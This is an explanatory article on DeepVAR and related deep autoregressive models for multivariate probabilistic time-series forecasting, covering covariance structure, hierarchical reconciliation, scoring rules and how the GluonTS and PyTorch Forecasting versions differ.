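# DeepVAR and deep autoregressive multivariate forecasting

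## Joint forecasts, covariance and sums that must add up

Multivariate forecasting means predicting many related time series at once, such as the electricity use of several hundred customers or the number of visitors to each region of a country. DeepVAR is a neural network that takes in the recent values of all the series and outputs a single joint probability distribution over their next values, including how those values are likely to move together. "Deep" refers to the neural network, and VAR stands for vector autoregression, a linear model that economists had already used for decades.

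Work on DeepVAR and related models faces two recurring difficulties. Fully describing how N series move together takes a number of parameters that grows with the square of N, which quickly becomes unmanageable. And when some series are totals of others, the forecast for a total may not equal the sum of the forecasts for its parts.

### Marginal and joint forecasts

A point forecast is a single number, such as 100 units next week. A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes, and many decisions depend on the spread of those outcomes. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026) point out in *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* that in stock control the cheapest order quantity is a quantile of the distribution (the level that demand stays below with, say, 95% probability), not its mean. The median is often zero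 for a slow-selling product, so it doesn't help in deciding how much to order.

Forecasting programs often represent the distribution by samples, each of which is one possible future. If there are 400 samples of next week's demand, their average estimates the mean, and the 20th largest is roughly the 95th percentile.

A marginal distribution is the forecast distribution of one series taken alone. A joint predictive distribution covers the future values of all the series together, so each sample from it is a row of numbers, one per series. Suppose a shop has 400 such rows for umbrellas and raincoats, and someone shuffles the raincoat column. Each product's marginal distribution stays the same because its column still contains the same 400 numbers. But the joint distribution changes, because the shuffle breaks the link between high umbrella sales and high raincoat sales in rainy weeks.

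The loss matters as soon as anyone adds the series up. Take two series whose forecasts each have a standard deviation of 10, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The variance of their sum is

$$10^2 + 10^2 + 2\rho \cdot 10 \cdot 10 = 200(1+\rho).$$

If two series each have a standard deviation of 10, their sum has a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1, at a correlation of 0, 19.0 at 0.8 and 6.3 at −0.8. If the distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), a warehouse that wants to cover total demand 95% of the time needs about 23, 31 or 10 units above the mean, respectively, but it cannot work out which case holds from the two marginal forecasts. The effect grows with the number of series. The sum of 100 independent series with standard deviation 10 has a standard deviation of 100. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, which would be hard to spot on a plot of any two of them, the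 standard deviation of the sum rises to 330. Zambon and colleagues warn that assuming independence typically understates the uncertainty of totals.

The joint distribution is useful for more than forecasting totals. Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues (2019) give two examples in *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes*, the paper behind the model now known as DeepVAR. An investor needs a forecast of how assets move together to build a portfolio of minimum risk. In anomaly detection for a fleet of computers, several machines drifting from their usual behavior at once can be cause for alarm even if no single machine looks odd.

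### Classical models and their parameter counts

The standard summary of joint movement is the covariance matrix Σ, an N by N table with the variances of the forecast errors on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair off it. For the two series above, at correlation 0.8,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 80 \\ 80 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table is symmetric, so it has N(N+1)/2 distinct entries.

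Vector autoregression predicts each series as a weighted sum of the past values of every series. In the version that Salinas and colleagues used as a baseline,

$$y_t = c + B_1\, y_{t-1} + B_\ell\, y_{t-\ell} + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $y_t$ is the vector of all N values at time t, c is a vector of constants, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error, with covariance Σ. The lag ℓ is the length of the seasonal cycle. $B_1$ and $B_\ell$ are N by N matrices. The entry in row 3, column 7 of $B_1$ is the effect of yesterday's value of series 7 on today's value of series 3. Together, $B_1$, $B_\ell$ and c contain 2N² + N coefficients, not counting the entries of Σ.

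A plain VAR also keeps Σ fixed, although the correlations between solar plants, for example, are quite different at noon and at midnight. The classical model of a changing covariance is multivariate GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), in which today's covariance matrix depends on recent errors and recent covariance matrices. In its most general one-lag form, each of the M = N(N+1)/2 distinct entries of Σ is a linear function of a constant, all M entries of the previous matrix and all M products of the previous errors. The model therefore has M + 2M² parameters, and this number grows with the fourth power of N.

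The table works these counts out for three of the datasets in the 2019 paper.

| Dataset | Series (N) | Time steps for training | VAR coefficients | Distinct entries of Σ | Most general GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 8 | 6,071 | 136 | 36 | 2,628 |
| Electricity | 370 | 5,790 | 274,170 | 68,635 | 9.4 billion |
| Wikipedia page views | 2,000 | 792 | 8,002,000 | 2,001,000 | 8 trillion |

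For the Wikipedia data, each equation of the VAR has 4,001 coefficients, with fewer than 800 days of data to estimate them from. Salinas and colleagues therefore fitted their VAR with the lasso, a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. For GARCH, they used a variant that builds the errors from independent factors through a fixed matrix, so that only the factors' variances change over time. This reduces the number of parameters to the order of N². Even so, of all the specifications they tried, only one of the simplest converged consistently on even the smallest of their datasets. They concluded that the classical methods, even with these shortcuts, remain unsuited to problems with more than a few hundred series. DeepVAR usually handles large numbers of series by having a network output a compressed covariance, built from a few shared factors plus separate noise for each series.

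### Hierarchies and coherent forecasts

Many collections of series contain their own totals. Shops add up to regions and regions to a country. The most detailed series in such a hierarchy are the bottom series, and the sums of them are the aggregate series. Write N_b for the number of bottom series and N, as before, for the number of all series. For one total and two parts,

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_{\text{total}} \\ y_1 \\ y_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

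The matrix of zeros and ones is the summing matrix S. Its top row adds the two parts to make the total, and the rows below copy each part unchanged. In general, S has N rows and N_b columns. *CLOVER* (Négiar, Olivares and colleagues, 2023) uses a monthly dataset of Australian tourism as a benchmark. The dataset has 304 bottom series and 555 series in all, because it sorts visitors both by region and by purpose of travel. A summing matrix can also describe this kind of "grouped" structure, even though it is not a single tree.

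Past data satisfy the constraint automatically. Forecasts need not, and if separate models forecast the three series, they almost never will. A coherent forecast is one in which every sampled future adds up. Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation*, put this formally. Start from a probability distribution for the bottom series alone, and take any set B of bottom outcomes. Applying S to everything in B gives a set S(B) of complete outcomes, totals included. The forecast is coherent if

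$$P\big(S(B)\big) = P_{\text{bottom}}(B) \quad \text{for every } B,$$

which leaves zero probability for any outcome that does not add up. In the three-series example the outcomes that do add up form a flat plane in three-dimensional space, and a coherent forecast puts all of its probability on that plane.

The covariance matrix of a coherent forecast has a telltale form. For the two parts with standard deviation 10 and correlation 0.8, the covariance of the total and the parts together is

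$$S\,\Sigma_{\text{bottom}}\,S^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 360 & 180 & 180 \\ 180 & 100 & 80 \\ 180 & 80 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 360 in the corner is the variance of the sum calculated earlier. The first row is the sum of the other two, so the three series have only two independent directions of uncertainty. A network that can output any covariance matrix for the three series won't necessarily produce one whose rows add up this way.

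Coherence applies to samples. The means of coherent samples add up under constraints like these, but their quantiles generally do not. If the two series are independent and Gaussian, the 95th percentile of each is 16.4 above its mean, which adds to 32.9, but the 95th percentile of the total is 23.3 above its mean. The total is lower because both series are unlikely to have a very high week at once. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, measured this gap on Australian tourism data from 28 successive starting dates. They compared the sum of the bottom series' 95th percentiles with the 95th percentile of the summed samples at the national level. The median gap was 159.9% of the width of the national 90% prediction interval, so a planner who adds up reported percentiles can get a total that is far off even when the forecast is coherent.

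### Making forecasts add up

The oldest remedies forecast at only one level. Bottom-up forecasting predicts the bottom series and sums them, while top-down forecasting predicts the total and splits it, usually in historical proportions. Both give coherent forecasts but ignore information in the other levels. Bottom-up forecasting is weakest in retail, where sales of a single item in a single shop are mostly noise but the totals are much smoother.

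Reconciliation uses forecasts from every level. A forecaster first produces "base" forecasts for all N series, ignoring the constraint, and then adjusts them until they add up. The linear methods share one formula, which *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) sets out:

$$\tilde{y} = S\,G\,\hat{y}.$$

The matrix G turns the N base forecasts $\hat{y}$ into N_b bottom forecasts, and S adds these back up. In the bottom-up method, G keeps only the bottom forecasts.

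Suppose the base forecasts are 100 for the total and 40 and 50 for the parts, which leaves a gap of 10. Bottom-up adds the parts to get a total of 90. Top-down keeps the total of 100 and splits it by historical shares, say 45% and 55%, into parts of 45 and 55. The simplest reconciliation, ordinary least squares, uses $G = (S^{\top}S)^{-1}S^{\top}$ and projects the forecasts onto the nearest point on the plane where the parts add up to the total. This lowers the total by 3.3 and raises each part by 3.3, giving 96.7, 43.3 and 53.3.

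Equal sharing makes little sense if one forecast is far less reliable than another. Weighted methods, of which the best known is MinT (minimum trace), use the covariance of the base forecast errors to adjust uncertain forecasts more. In an example from Hu and Kang, two stores have expected demands of 40 and 60, with variances of 400 and 100, and management fixes the total at 85. An unweighted projection takes 7.5 from each store, giving 32.5 and 52.5. Weighting by variance takes 12 from the volatile store and 3 from the steady one, giving 28 and 57. Both answers add up to 85, but neither is a good stock plan, because shortages cost more than surpluses, especially at the volatile store. Hu and Kang put the expected loss at 123 for the unweighted answer and 144 for the weighted one. The best plan that adds up to 85 gives the volatile store 51 units and has an expected loss of only 91. Adding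 up is therefore a fairly weak requirement, since coherent forecasts can still be bad for the purpose at hand.

For a long time, work on forecast reconciliation dealt only with means. Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman (2017), in *Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series*, called that a fundamental limitation, proposed an algorithm for whole distributions and tested it on electricity smart-meter data. Panagiotelis and colleagues later proved the general result that applying the reconciliation formula to each sample of an incoherent forecast produces samples from the reconciled distribution. The model that generates the samples and the step that makes them add up can therefore be separate pieces of software.

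Zambon and colleagues note that projection may produce negative sales when applied to retail data. For example, a sample with a total of 2 and parts of 0 and 5 projects to a total of 3 and parts of −1 and 4. They add that projection scales poorly to large hierarchies because it requires either inverting very large matrices or numerical optimization.

### Scoring a distribution against one outcome

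A forecast is a whole distribution, but the world supplies only one outcome. The usual way to compare the two is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast with cumulative distribution function F and an outcome y,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2 dx = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'| ,$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. In the right-hand form, the first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome, and the second is a credit for spread, without which a forecaster would do best by always quoting a single number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, who write the score with the opposite sign, show that it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean: the true distribution, and no other, gets the best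 score on average. For a point forecast the CRPS is just the absolute error. It also equals twice the quantile loss (the penalty for a misplaced quantile) averaged over all quantile levels, and programs often compute it that way.

If a forecast puts equal probability on 8 and 12 and the outcome is 12, the average distance to the outcome is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Two independent draws from the forecast differ by 4 half the time and by 0 otherwise, so their average difference is 2 and the credit is half that, or 1. The CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1. A point forecast of 10 would score 2.

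Results for many series need some way of adding up. The scaled CRPS totals the scores over a group of series, and over all the steps h of the forecast, and divides by the total size of the actual values:

$$\text{scaled CRPS} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{h} \text{CRPS}(F_{i,h},\, y_{i,h})}{\sum_{i}\sum_{h} |y_{i,h}|}.$$

Négiar and colleagues report it separately for each level of a hierarchy. But it is built entirely from marginal forecasts, so the umbrella and raincoat shuffle would leave it unchanged. CRPS-Sum, which Salinas and colleagues reported alongside the plain CRPS, adds the series together within each sample and scores the distribution of the sum:

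$$\text{CRPS-Sum} = \text{CRPS}\Big(F_{\text{sum}},\ \sum_{i} y_{i}\Big).$$

The energy score compares whole vectors. It replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between vectors, raised to a power β between 0 and 2:

$$\text{ES}(F,y) = E\lVert Y-y\rVert^{\beta} - \tfrac{1}{2}E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert^{\beta}.$$

With one series and β = 1 this is the CRPS again.

A small extension of the example shows how the scores differ. Two series both turn out to be 12. One forecast gives equal chances to (8, 8) and (12, 12), so the series move together. Another gives equal chances to (8, 12) and (12, 8), so they move in opposite directions. Both forecasts give each series, taken alone, an equal chance of being 8 or 12.

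| Forecast | CRPS of each series | Scaled CRPS | CRPS-Sum | Energy score (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) or (12, 12) | 1 | 0.083 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (8, 12) or (12, 8) | 1 | 0.083 | 4 | 2.59 |

Only the last two columns reflect the difference in dependence, and the effect may be small on realistic forecasts. If two Gaussian series, each with standard deviation 10, have a correlation of 0.8, treating them as independent raises the expected CRPS-Sum only from 10.7 to 10.9.

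A more traditional choice is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that it is improper for comparing coherent with incoherent forecasts, meaning that an incoherent forecast can score better than the true distribution. They instead used the energy score to test whether reconciliation improves accuracy or only makes the forecasts add up. On simulated Gaussian data from a seven-series hierarchy, least-squares and MinT reconciliation both scored significantly better than the unadjusted base forecasts, and better than bottom-up, for all four methods of generating the base forecasts.

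### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network processes a series one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step it combines the old state with the newest observation to compute a new state, using the same learned weights each time. The state thus works as a running summary of the past, and training determines what goes into it. LSTM (long short-term memory) is the variety that Salinas and colleagues used. The paper *DeepHGNN* (2024) writes DeepVAR in this form:

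$$(\mu_t, \Sigma_t) = \Psi(x_t,\, y_{t-1},\, h_{t-1};\, \Phi), \qquad y_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t).$$

Ψ is the network, Φ its weights, $h_{t-1}$ the hidden state, and $x_t$ the known inputs, such as the day of the week. As in a classical VAR, the forecast for each series depends on the past values of all of them, but here the relation can be nonlinear and the covariance can change at every step. To forecast further ahead, the program draws a sample of $y_t$, feeds it back in as if it had been observed, and repeats. Each complete run gives one joint scenario for all N series.

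## From DeepAR to DeepVAR, 2017 to 2019

DeepVAR extends DeepAR, a model that Amazon researchers built to forecast the sales of individual products. Forecasters usually fitted a separate model to each series, which requires a reasonably long history for every product and a lot of manual work when there are half a million of them. In *DeepAR*, Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) trained one recurrent network on all the series. DeepAR is therefore a global model, meaning that all the series share one set of weights. A product that went on sale three weeks ago has almost no history of its own, but the network has already learned from thousands of other products how sales tend to change after a launch.

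### How DeepAR works

DeepAR runs through one series at a time. For series i, the network computes a new hidden state from the previous state, the previous value and the known inputs:

$$h_{i,t} = \varphi(h_{i,t-1},\; y_{i,t-1},\; x_{i,t}).$$

The function φ is an LSTM. All series share its weights, so φ has no index i, but the state has one because the network runs separately on each series. The known inputs $x_{i,t}$ include the week or hour, the age of the series and a learned vector for the product's category. A retailer can add prices or promotions if it knows them in advance.

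A small output layer then turns the state into the parameters of a probability distribution for the next value. With a Gaussian, these are a mean and a standard deviation:

$$\mu_{i,t} = w_\mu^{\top} h_{i,t} + b_\mu, \qquad \sigma_{i,t} = \log\!\big(1 + \exp(w_\sigma^{\top} h_{i,t} + b_\sigma)\big).$$

The softplus function in the second formula, log(1 + exp(·)), keeps the standard deviation positive. Sales are whole numbers, so the 2017 paper models them with a negative binomial distribution. Its variance is μ + αμ², and the network outputs both μ and α.

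Training looks for the weights that give the highest probability to what actually happened. It maximizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log \ell(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}),$$

where ℓ is the probability, or for a Gaussian the density, that the forecast gave to the actual value. All the historical values are known, so the program can compute every term directly and improve the weights by gradient descent. It trains on windows with many different starting dates. Some windows begin before a product's first sale, with zeros in the empty weeks, which gives the network practice at forecasting new products.

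Sales at Amazon differ between products by several orders of magnitude, and a neural network handles such a wide range of inputs poorly. DeepAR therefore divides each series by a scale factor $\nu_i$, equal to one plus its average recent value, and multiplies the network's output for the mean by the same factor. If one product averages 2 sales a week and another 2,000, their scale factors are 3 and 2,001. A raw output of 1.5 for the mean then gives forecasts of 4.5 and about 3,000. For α, DeepAR divides the raw output by $\sqrt{\nu_i}$, which makes the larger product's forecast narrower relative to its mean. With a raw output of 0.5 for both products, the standard deviation is 3.2 for the small one (71% of its mean) and 322 for the large one (11%). DeepAR also picks training windows with probability proportional to $\nu_i$, since uniform sampling would rarely select the few best sellers.

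These adjustments made a large difference. Salinas and colleagues compared DeepAR with the strongest earlier method on Amazon's weekly sales, using the quantile loss at the median and the 90th percentile. DeepAR's average loss was 15% lower for a set of 534,884 products and 23% lower for a subset of 39,700. For a similar network without the scaling and the weighted choice of windows, the loss was only 7% lower than the earlier method's on the full set, and 17% higher on the subset.

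DeepAR forecasts several weeks ahead by feeding its own draws back in, as DeepVAR does, but one series at a time. The 2017 experiments drew 200 of these sample paths per series. The paths preserve the links between weeks. Shuffling the samples separately within each week removes those links, much like the umbrella and raincoat shuffle but across time. This cannot change the forecasts for single weeks, but in the paper's test it made the forecast for nine-week totals less well calibrated and raised its loss at the 90th percentile by 10%.

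### What DeepAR leaves out

DeepAR has no comparable link between products. Its training objective is a plain sum with separate terms for each series, and the forecast splits up in the same way:

$$p(y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+\tau} \mid \text{past}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{t=T+1}^{T+\tau} \ell(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}).$$

Sample path 17 for umbrellas is unrelated to sample path 17 for raincoats, so shuffling the raincoat paths would make no difference. *DeepVARwT* (2022) makes the same point about a group of global models, noting that their simple additive loss requires independent series and leaves out any information about how the series depend on each other.

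DeepAR shares its weights across series but draws each series' random variation separately. The shared weights let the network learn that umbrellas and raincoats both sell better in October, and a common calendar input can then raise both means in the same week. But DeepAR draws the effect of an unpredicted wet week separately for each product, so some paths have high umbrella sales and low raincoat sales when the same rain should raise both. This hardly matters to a buyer who orders each product on its own, but for the 100 weakly correlated series in the earlier example, DeepAR would report less than a third of the true standard deviation of the total.

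### One state for all series

Two of DeepAR's three authors, Salinas and Gasthaus, returned to the problem in 2019 with new co-authors. The most straightforward multivariate model that Salinas and colleagues tested, now usually called DeepVAR, simply drops the index i from the state:

$$h_t = \varphi(h_{t-1},\; y_{t-\ell_1}, \dots, y_{t-\ell_L},\; x_t), \qquad (\mu_t, \Sigma_t) = g(h_t), \qquad y_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t).$$

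Now $y_t$ is the vector of all N values, and the network keeps a single state for all the series. The lags $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_L$ depend on the frequency of the data. For hourly data they are 1, 24 and 168, so the network receives the values from the previous hour, the same hour a day earlier and the same hour a week earlier. It also receives the hour of the day, day of the week and day of the month as one number each. With 370 electricity customers, the input for each hour is 3 × 370 + 3 = 1,113 numbers. The network in the 2019 experiments had two layers of 40 units, so the output layer g has to compute a mean for each customer and the entries of Σ from the 40 numbers of the top layer. Series of very different sizes still need rescaling first, as in DeepAR.

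The forecast for τ steps is a product over time only:

$$p(y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+\tau} \mid y_1, \dots, y_T) = \prod_{t=T+1}^{T+\tau} p(y_t \mid h_t).$$

Any joint distribution can be written as a product of one factor per time step, each conditional on all earlier steps. The model assumes that the state $h_t$ can replace those earlier steps. DeepAR's formula also has a product over the series, which is absent here because each factor is a joint distribution for all N series.

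The training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which for a Gaussian is

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid h_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \Big[ (y_t - \mu_t)^{\top} \Sigma_t^{-1} (y_t - \mu_t) + \log|\Sigma_t| + N \log 2\pi \Big].$$

The first term penalizes misses, more heavily in directions where the predicted variance is small. The second term, the log-determinant of Σ, penalizes forecasts that are too wide.

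The network can learn correlations between series by minimizing this loss. Suppose two series each have a forecast mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, with a forecast correlation of 0.8. If both observed values are 110, the loss for that step is 6.5. If one is 110 and the other is 90, the loss is 10.9. With a forecast correlation of zero, the loss would be 7.4 in either case. So if the forecasts for two series usually miss in the same direction, gradient descent can lower the loss by raising the predicted covariance, without any labels for which series are related.

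Training goes as follows:

1. Choose a random slice of consecutive time steps, with the same dates for all N series. For hourly data in 2019 the slice was 48 hours long, 24 to build up the state and 24 to forecast.
2. Run the network through the slice with the real values as inputs, and compute $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ at each step.
3. Compare them with the actual $y_t$ to get the loss.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, then start again with new slices. The 2019 experiments made 10,000 such updates, each on a batch of 16.

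Forecasting uses the same network but has no real values to feed it after time T:

1. Run the network over the most recent observed steps to get the starting state.
2. Compute the mean and covariance for the next step.
3. Draw one vector from that distribution, with a value for every series.
4. Feed the vector back in as if it had been an observation, together with the calendar inputs for the following step, and update the state.
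5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the forecast. The result is one scenario, a table with τ rows and N columns.
6. Go back to the starting state and draw another scenario. Salinas and colleagues drew 400. The running time rises in proportion to the number of scenarios.

### Correlated samples from a diagonal Σ

If Σ is diagonal, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each series and no covariances. The sampled values of different series are then independent at the first forecast step but usually dependent at later ones, because of the fourth step of the sampling loop. In DeepAR, they are independent throughout. Salinas and colleagues mention this dependence only in a footnote, but it's one of the main differences between the two models.

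Consider two neighboring roads, A and B, with traffic that flows from A to B. At step 1 both have a mean of 100 cars and a standard deviation of 10, and the draws are independent. Now suppose that the network has learned the following rule for step 2 (a real LSTM would compute something more complicated):

$$\mu_{A,2} = 100 + 0.8\,(y_{A,1} - 100), \qquad \mu_{B,2} = 100 + 0.6\,(y_{A,1} - 100).$$

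Again, the step 2 draws around these means are independent with a standard deviation of 10. Two scenarios might look like this:

| | Step 1 draws (A, B) | Step 2 means (A, B) | Step 2 draws (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 115, 97 | 112, 109 | 108, 114 |
| Scenario 2 | 90, 104 | 92, 94 | 98, 87 |

In scenario 1, road A is busy at step 1. That number enters the shared state and raises the means of both roads at step 2. In scenario 2, road A is quiet, and both means fall. Across many scenarios, then, the two roads tend to be busy or quiet together at step 2. Their shared variation gives a covariance of 0.8 × 0.6 × 10² = 48. The variances are 100 + 64 = 164 for A and 100 + 36 = 136 for B, so the correlation is 48/√(164 × 136), or 0.32. The two roads' total at step 2 has a standard deviation of 19.9, compared with 17.3 if they were independent with the same variances. The model also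 links the roads across time, with a correlation of 0.51 between A at step 1 and B at step 2.

In DeepAR, the 115 would enter only road A's state, so road B's mean at step 2 would be the same whether A was busy or quiet.

However, a diagonal Σ can only create correlation with a delay. If a cloud passes over two solar plants in the same hour, their output drops together, and a diagonal forecast for that hour cannot represent this dependence. A one-step forecast from a diagonal DeepVAR therefore leaves out dependence entirely, while a 24-step forecast can recover a good part of it. That recovery may help explain why a diagonal version came second on CRPS-Sum in the 2019 comparison.

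### Two designs under one name

Salinas and colleagues didn't use the name DeepVAR in their 2019 paper. They called the single-state model Vec-LSTM and used it mainly for comparison. They recommended a different model, GP-Copula (GP stands for Gaussian process), which runs the LSTM on each series separately, as DeepAR does, and then combines the separate states into one joint distribution.

The name DeepVAR spread through software. Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues (2019), in *GluonTS*, introduced an open-source Python library for this kind of model, developed at Amazon Web Services. The release notes *pypi gluonts 0.5.0* list a "DeepVAR model" and a "GP-Copula model" separately, so in GluonTS the name cannot mean GP-Copula. Liu and Lehrmann (2022), in *DynaConF*, state that DeepVAR is the model earlier work called Vec-LSTM, and they used the GluonTS implementation in their comparison. GluonTS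 later added a version for hierarchies, DeepVARHierarchicalEstimator, which lostella, in *0.11.0*, announced as an extension of DeepVAREstimator. *DeepVARwT* is a different model, a VAR with a trend that uses deep learning.

PyTorch Forecasting, another open-source library, also has a DeepVAR, but the name is misleading because no series receives the values of another as input. According to the library's *MultivariateNormalDistributionLoss*, a user gets a DeepVAR network by giving a DeepAR model this loss, a Gaussian with a low-rank covariance. The new loss changes the network's output and how the program scores it, but not the network's input. In *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.models.deepar._deepar*, each series is one row of a batch, and the LSTM runs on every row separately. When the program samples forward, it writes each row's last draw into that same row's input. Only the loss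 combines the series, using the multivariate class in *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.metrics.base_metrics._base_metrics*, which treats the rows of the batch as the dimensions of one joint distribution and draws them together.

PyTorch Forecasting's DeepVAR uses the GP design from 2019 without the copula, rather than Vec-LSTM. The parameter counts in the library's tutorial, *Autoregressive modelling with DeepAR and DeepVAR*, confirm this. The example has 100 series, a state of 30 numbers and a covariance of rank 30, but its output layer has only (30 + 1) × 32 = 992 parameters. The layer has 32 outputs (one mean, one variance and 30 factor loadings), each with 30 weights and a bias, and the model applies it to each series in turn. A Vec-LSTM would need separate outputs for each of the 100 series, which would take 99,200 parameters.

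| | DeepAR | DeepVAR in GluonTS (Vec-LSTM) | "DeepVAR" in PyTorch Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past values the network receives | One series | All series | One series |
| Hidden state | One per series | One for all | One per series |
| Correlation within a time step | None | Yes, unless Σ is diagonal | Yes |
| Effect of A's value now on B's mean at the next step | None | Yes | None |

The last row of the table matters most in practice. In a vector autoregression, by definition, the past of one series helps to predict the others. The PyTorch Forecasting model lacks this, so it could learn that roads A and B tend to be busy at the same time, but not that traffic on A reaches B an hour later. With a diagonal Σ it would reduce to DeepAR, whereas a diagonal Vec-LSTM would still produce the delayed correlation in the example above. A result for "DeepVAR" is therefore hard to interpret without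 knowing which library produced it. This confusion doesn't extend to DeepAR, which other packages reuse directly. For example, the automated machine-learning library AutoGluon wraps the GluonTS version.

The tutorial also shows that the learned covariances don't necessarily describe the data. Its series are artificial and uncorrelated, but after training, the model's correlations between pairs of series ranged from −0.76 to 0.98, and about one pair in seven was above 0.63. According to PyTorch Forecasting, the model probably needed longer training. A rank of 30 for 100 series also makes it easy for the model to fit spurious patterns.

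### Practical limits

DeepVAR works for a fixed set of series. Each position in its input and output vectors belongs to one series, such as one customer's, so if a customer leaves or a new one signs up, the layers no longer fit and the model needs retraining. DeepAR can forecast a new series without retraining. This difference matters a lot in retail, where the range of products changes often, and much less for road sensors or power plants.

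DeepVAR also has fewer separate histories to learn from than DeepAR. Given 2,000 Wikipedia pages with 792 days of data each, DeepAR can cut its training windows from 2,000 histories, while DeepVAR has a single history of a 2,000-entry vector and many more weights to fit. The per-series design with a joint output partly avoids this problem because it can train on a different random group of series each time. Salinas and colleagues suspected that this randomness makes overfitting harder and accounts for some of GP-Copula's advantage.

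Errors also carry over from one forecast step to the next, because the network receives its own draws instead of the true previous values it always received in training. Suppose the rule for road A in the example above adds 2 cars too many at every step. The error in A's mean is 2 at the first step and 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 at the second, and it gradually approaches 10. Road B's rule is correct, but it takes in 0.6 of A's previous error each time, so B's forecast ends up 6 cars too high. Because DeepVAR uses the previous values of each series to forecast the others, one badly modeled series can make the forecasts for the rest worse.

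It's hard to say how much this matters on real data. In 2017, Salinas and colleagues noted that the same gap causes severe problems in language tasks but saw no harm from it in forecasting. They tried feeding the network some of its own draws during training, which slowed training without making the forecasts significantly more accurate. But they tested DeepAR, where an error stays within its own series, so their results are weak evidence about DeepVAR.

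The weights are also fixed after training. Liu and Lehrmann argue that recurrent networks of this kind have no built-in way to handle a change in the relation between past and future, such as when a social media platform adds a feature that alters how people post. They say such a network tends either to miss these changes or to memorize the ones in its training data and be unable to adapt to new ones. Their own model lets some of the output weights drift over time. To limit the computation needed for many series, they replaced the joint covariance with a diagonal one.

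The input and output layers grow with N. For the 963 road sensors in the traffic dataset, three lags and a first layer of 40 units require about 460,000 input weights. The output layer needs about 470,000 more parameters for a covariance with 10 shared factors. Salinas and colleagues report 1.1 million parameters for this model, most of them in these two layers, and 44,000 for the per-series design. If the network outputs a full covariance matrix instead, the number of parameters rises to 38 million, nearly all of them in the output layer.

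## The covariance matrix and the 2019 experiments

Salinas and colleagues described the covariance matrix Σ with far fewer numbers than a full matrix requires, and tested this approach on six datasets.

### Three forms of Σ

A full Σ, with its own covariance for every pair of series, and a diagonal Σ, with none, are the two extremes. The low-rank-plus-diagonal form is a compromise between them:

$$\Sigma = D + VV^{\top}.$$

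D is a diagonal matrix of N positive variances, and V is an N by r matrix. The user chooses the rank r, which Salinas and colleagues set to 10 in their main experiments. The table compares the forms for the 963 road sensors in the traffic data. The operation counts are only orders of magnitude.

| Form of Σ | Covariance numbers per time step | For N = 963, r = 10 | Operations for one likelihood |
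|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | N | 963 | N, about 1,000 |
| Low rank plus diagonal | N(r + 1) | 10,593 | Nr² + r³, about 97,000 |
| Full | N(N + 1)/2 | 464,166 | N³, about 890 million |

A covariance matrix must be positive definite, meaning that every weighted sum of the series has a positive variance (unless all the weights are zero). If a network filled in 464,166 entries without constraints, the matrix would almost never be positive definite. Programs therefore usually have the network output a triangular matrix L with a positive diagonal, called the Cholesky factor, and set Σ = LLᵀ. This also reduces the likelihood computation to about N² operations, or 930,000. The low-rank form is positive definite as long as the entries of D are positive, which the softplus function guarantees.

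The matrix V has a simple interpretation. Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors*, write the forecast error at time t as

$$y_t - \mu_t = V f + \varepsilon, \qquad f \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_r), \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, D).$$

The r numbers in f are shared factors, and ε is separate noise for each series. Row i of V, written $v_i$, lists how strongly series i responds to each factor. The covariance of series i and j is $v_i^{\top} v_j$. This is the factor analysis model, which goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence.

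Suppose a shop sells hats, umbrellas and raincoats, and rain is the only shared factor. If sales respond to it with strengths of 1, 2 and 2, and each product has separate noise with variance 1, then

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = I + VV^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 & 4 \\ 2 & 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Umbrellas and raincoats have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8, and hats and umbrellas one of 2/√10 = 0.63.

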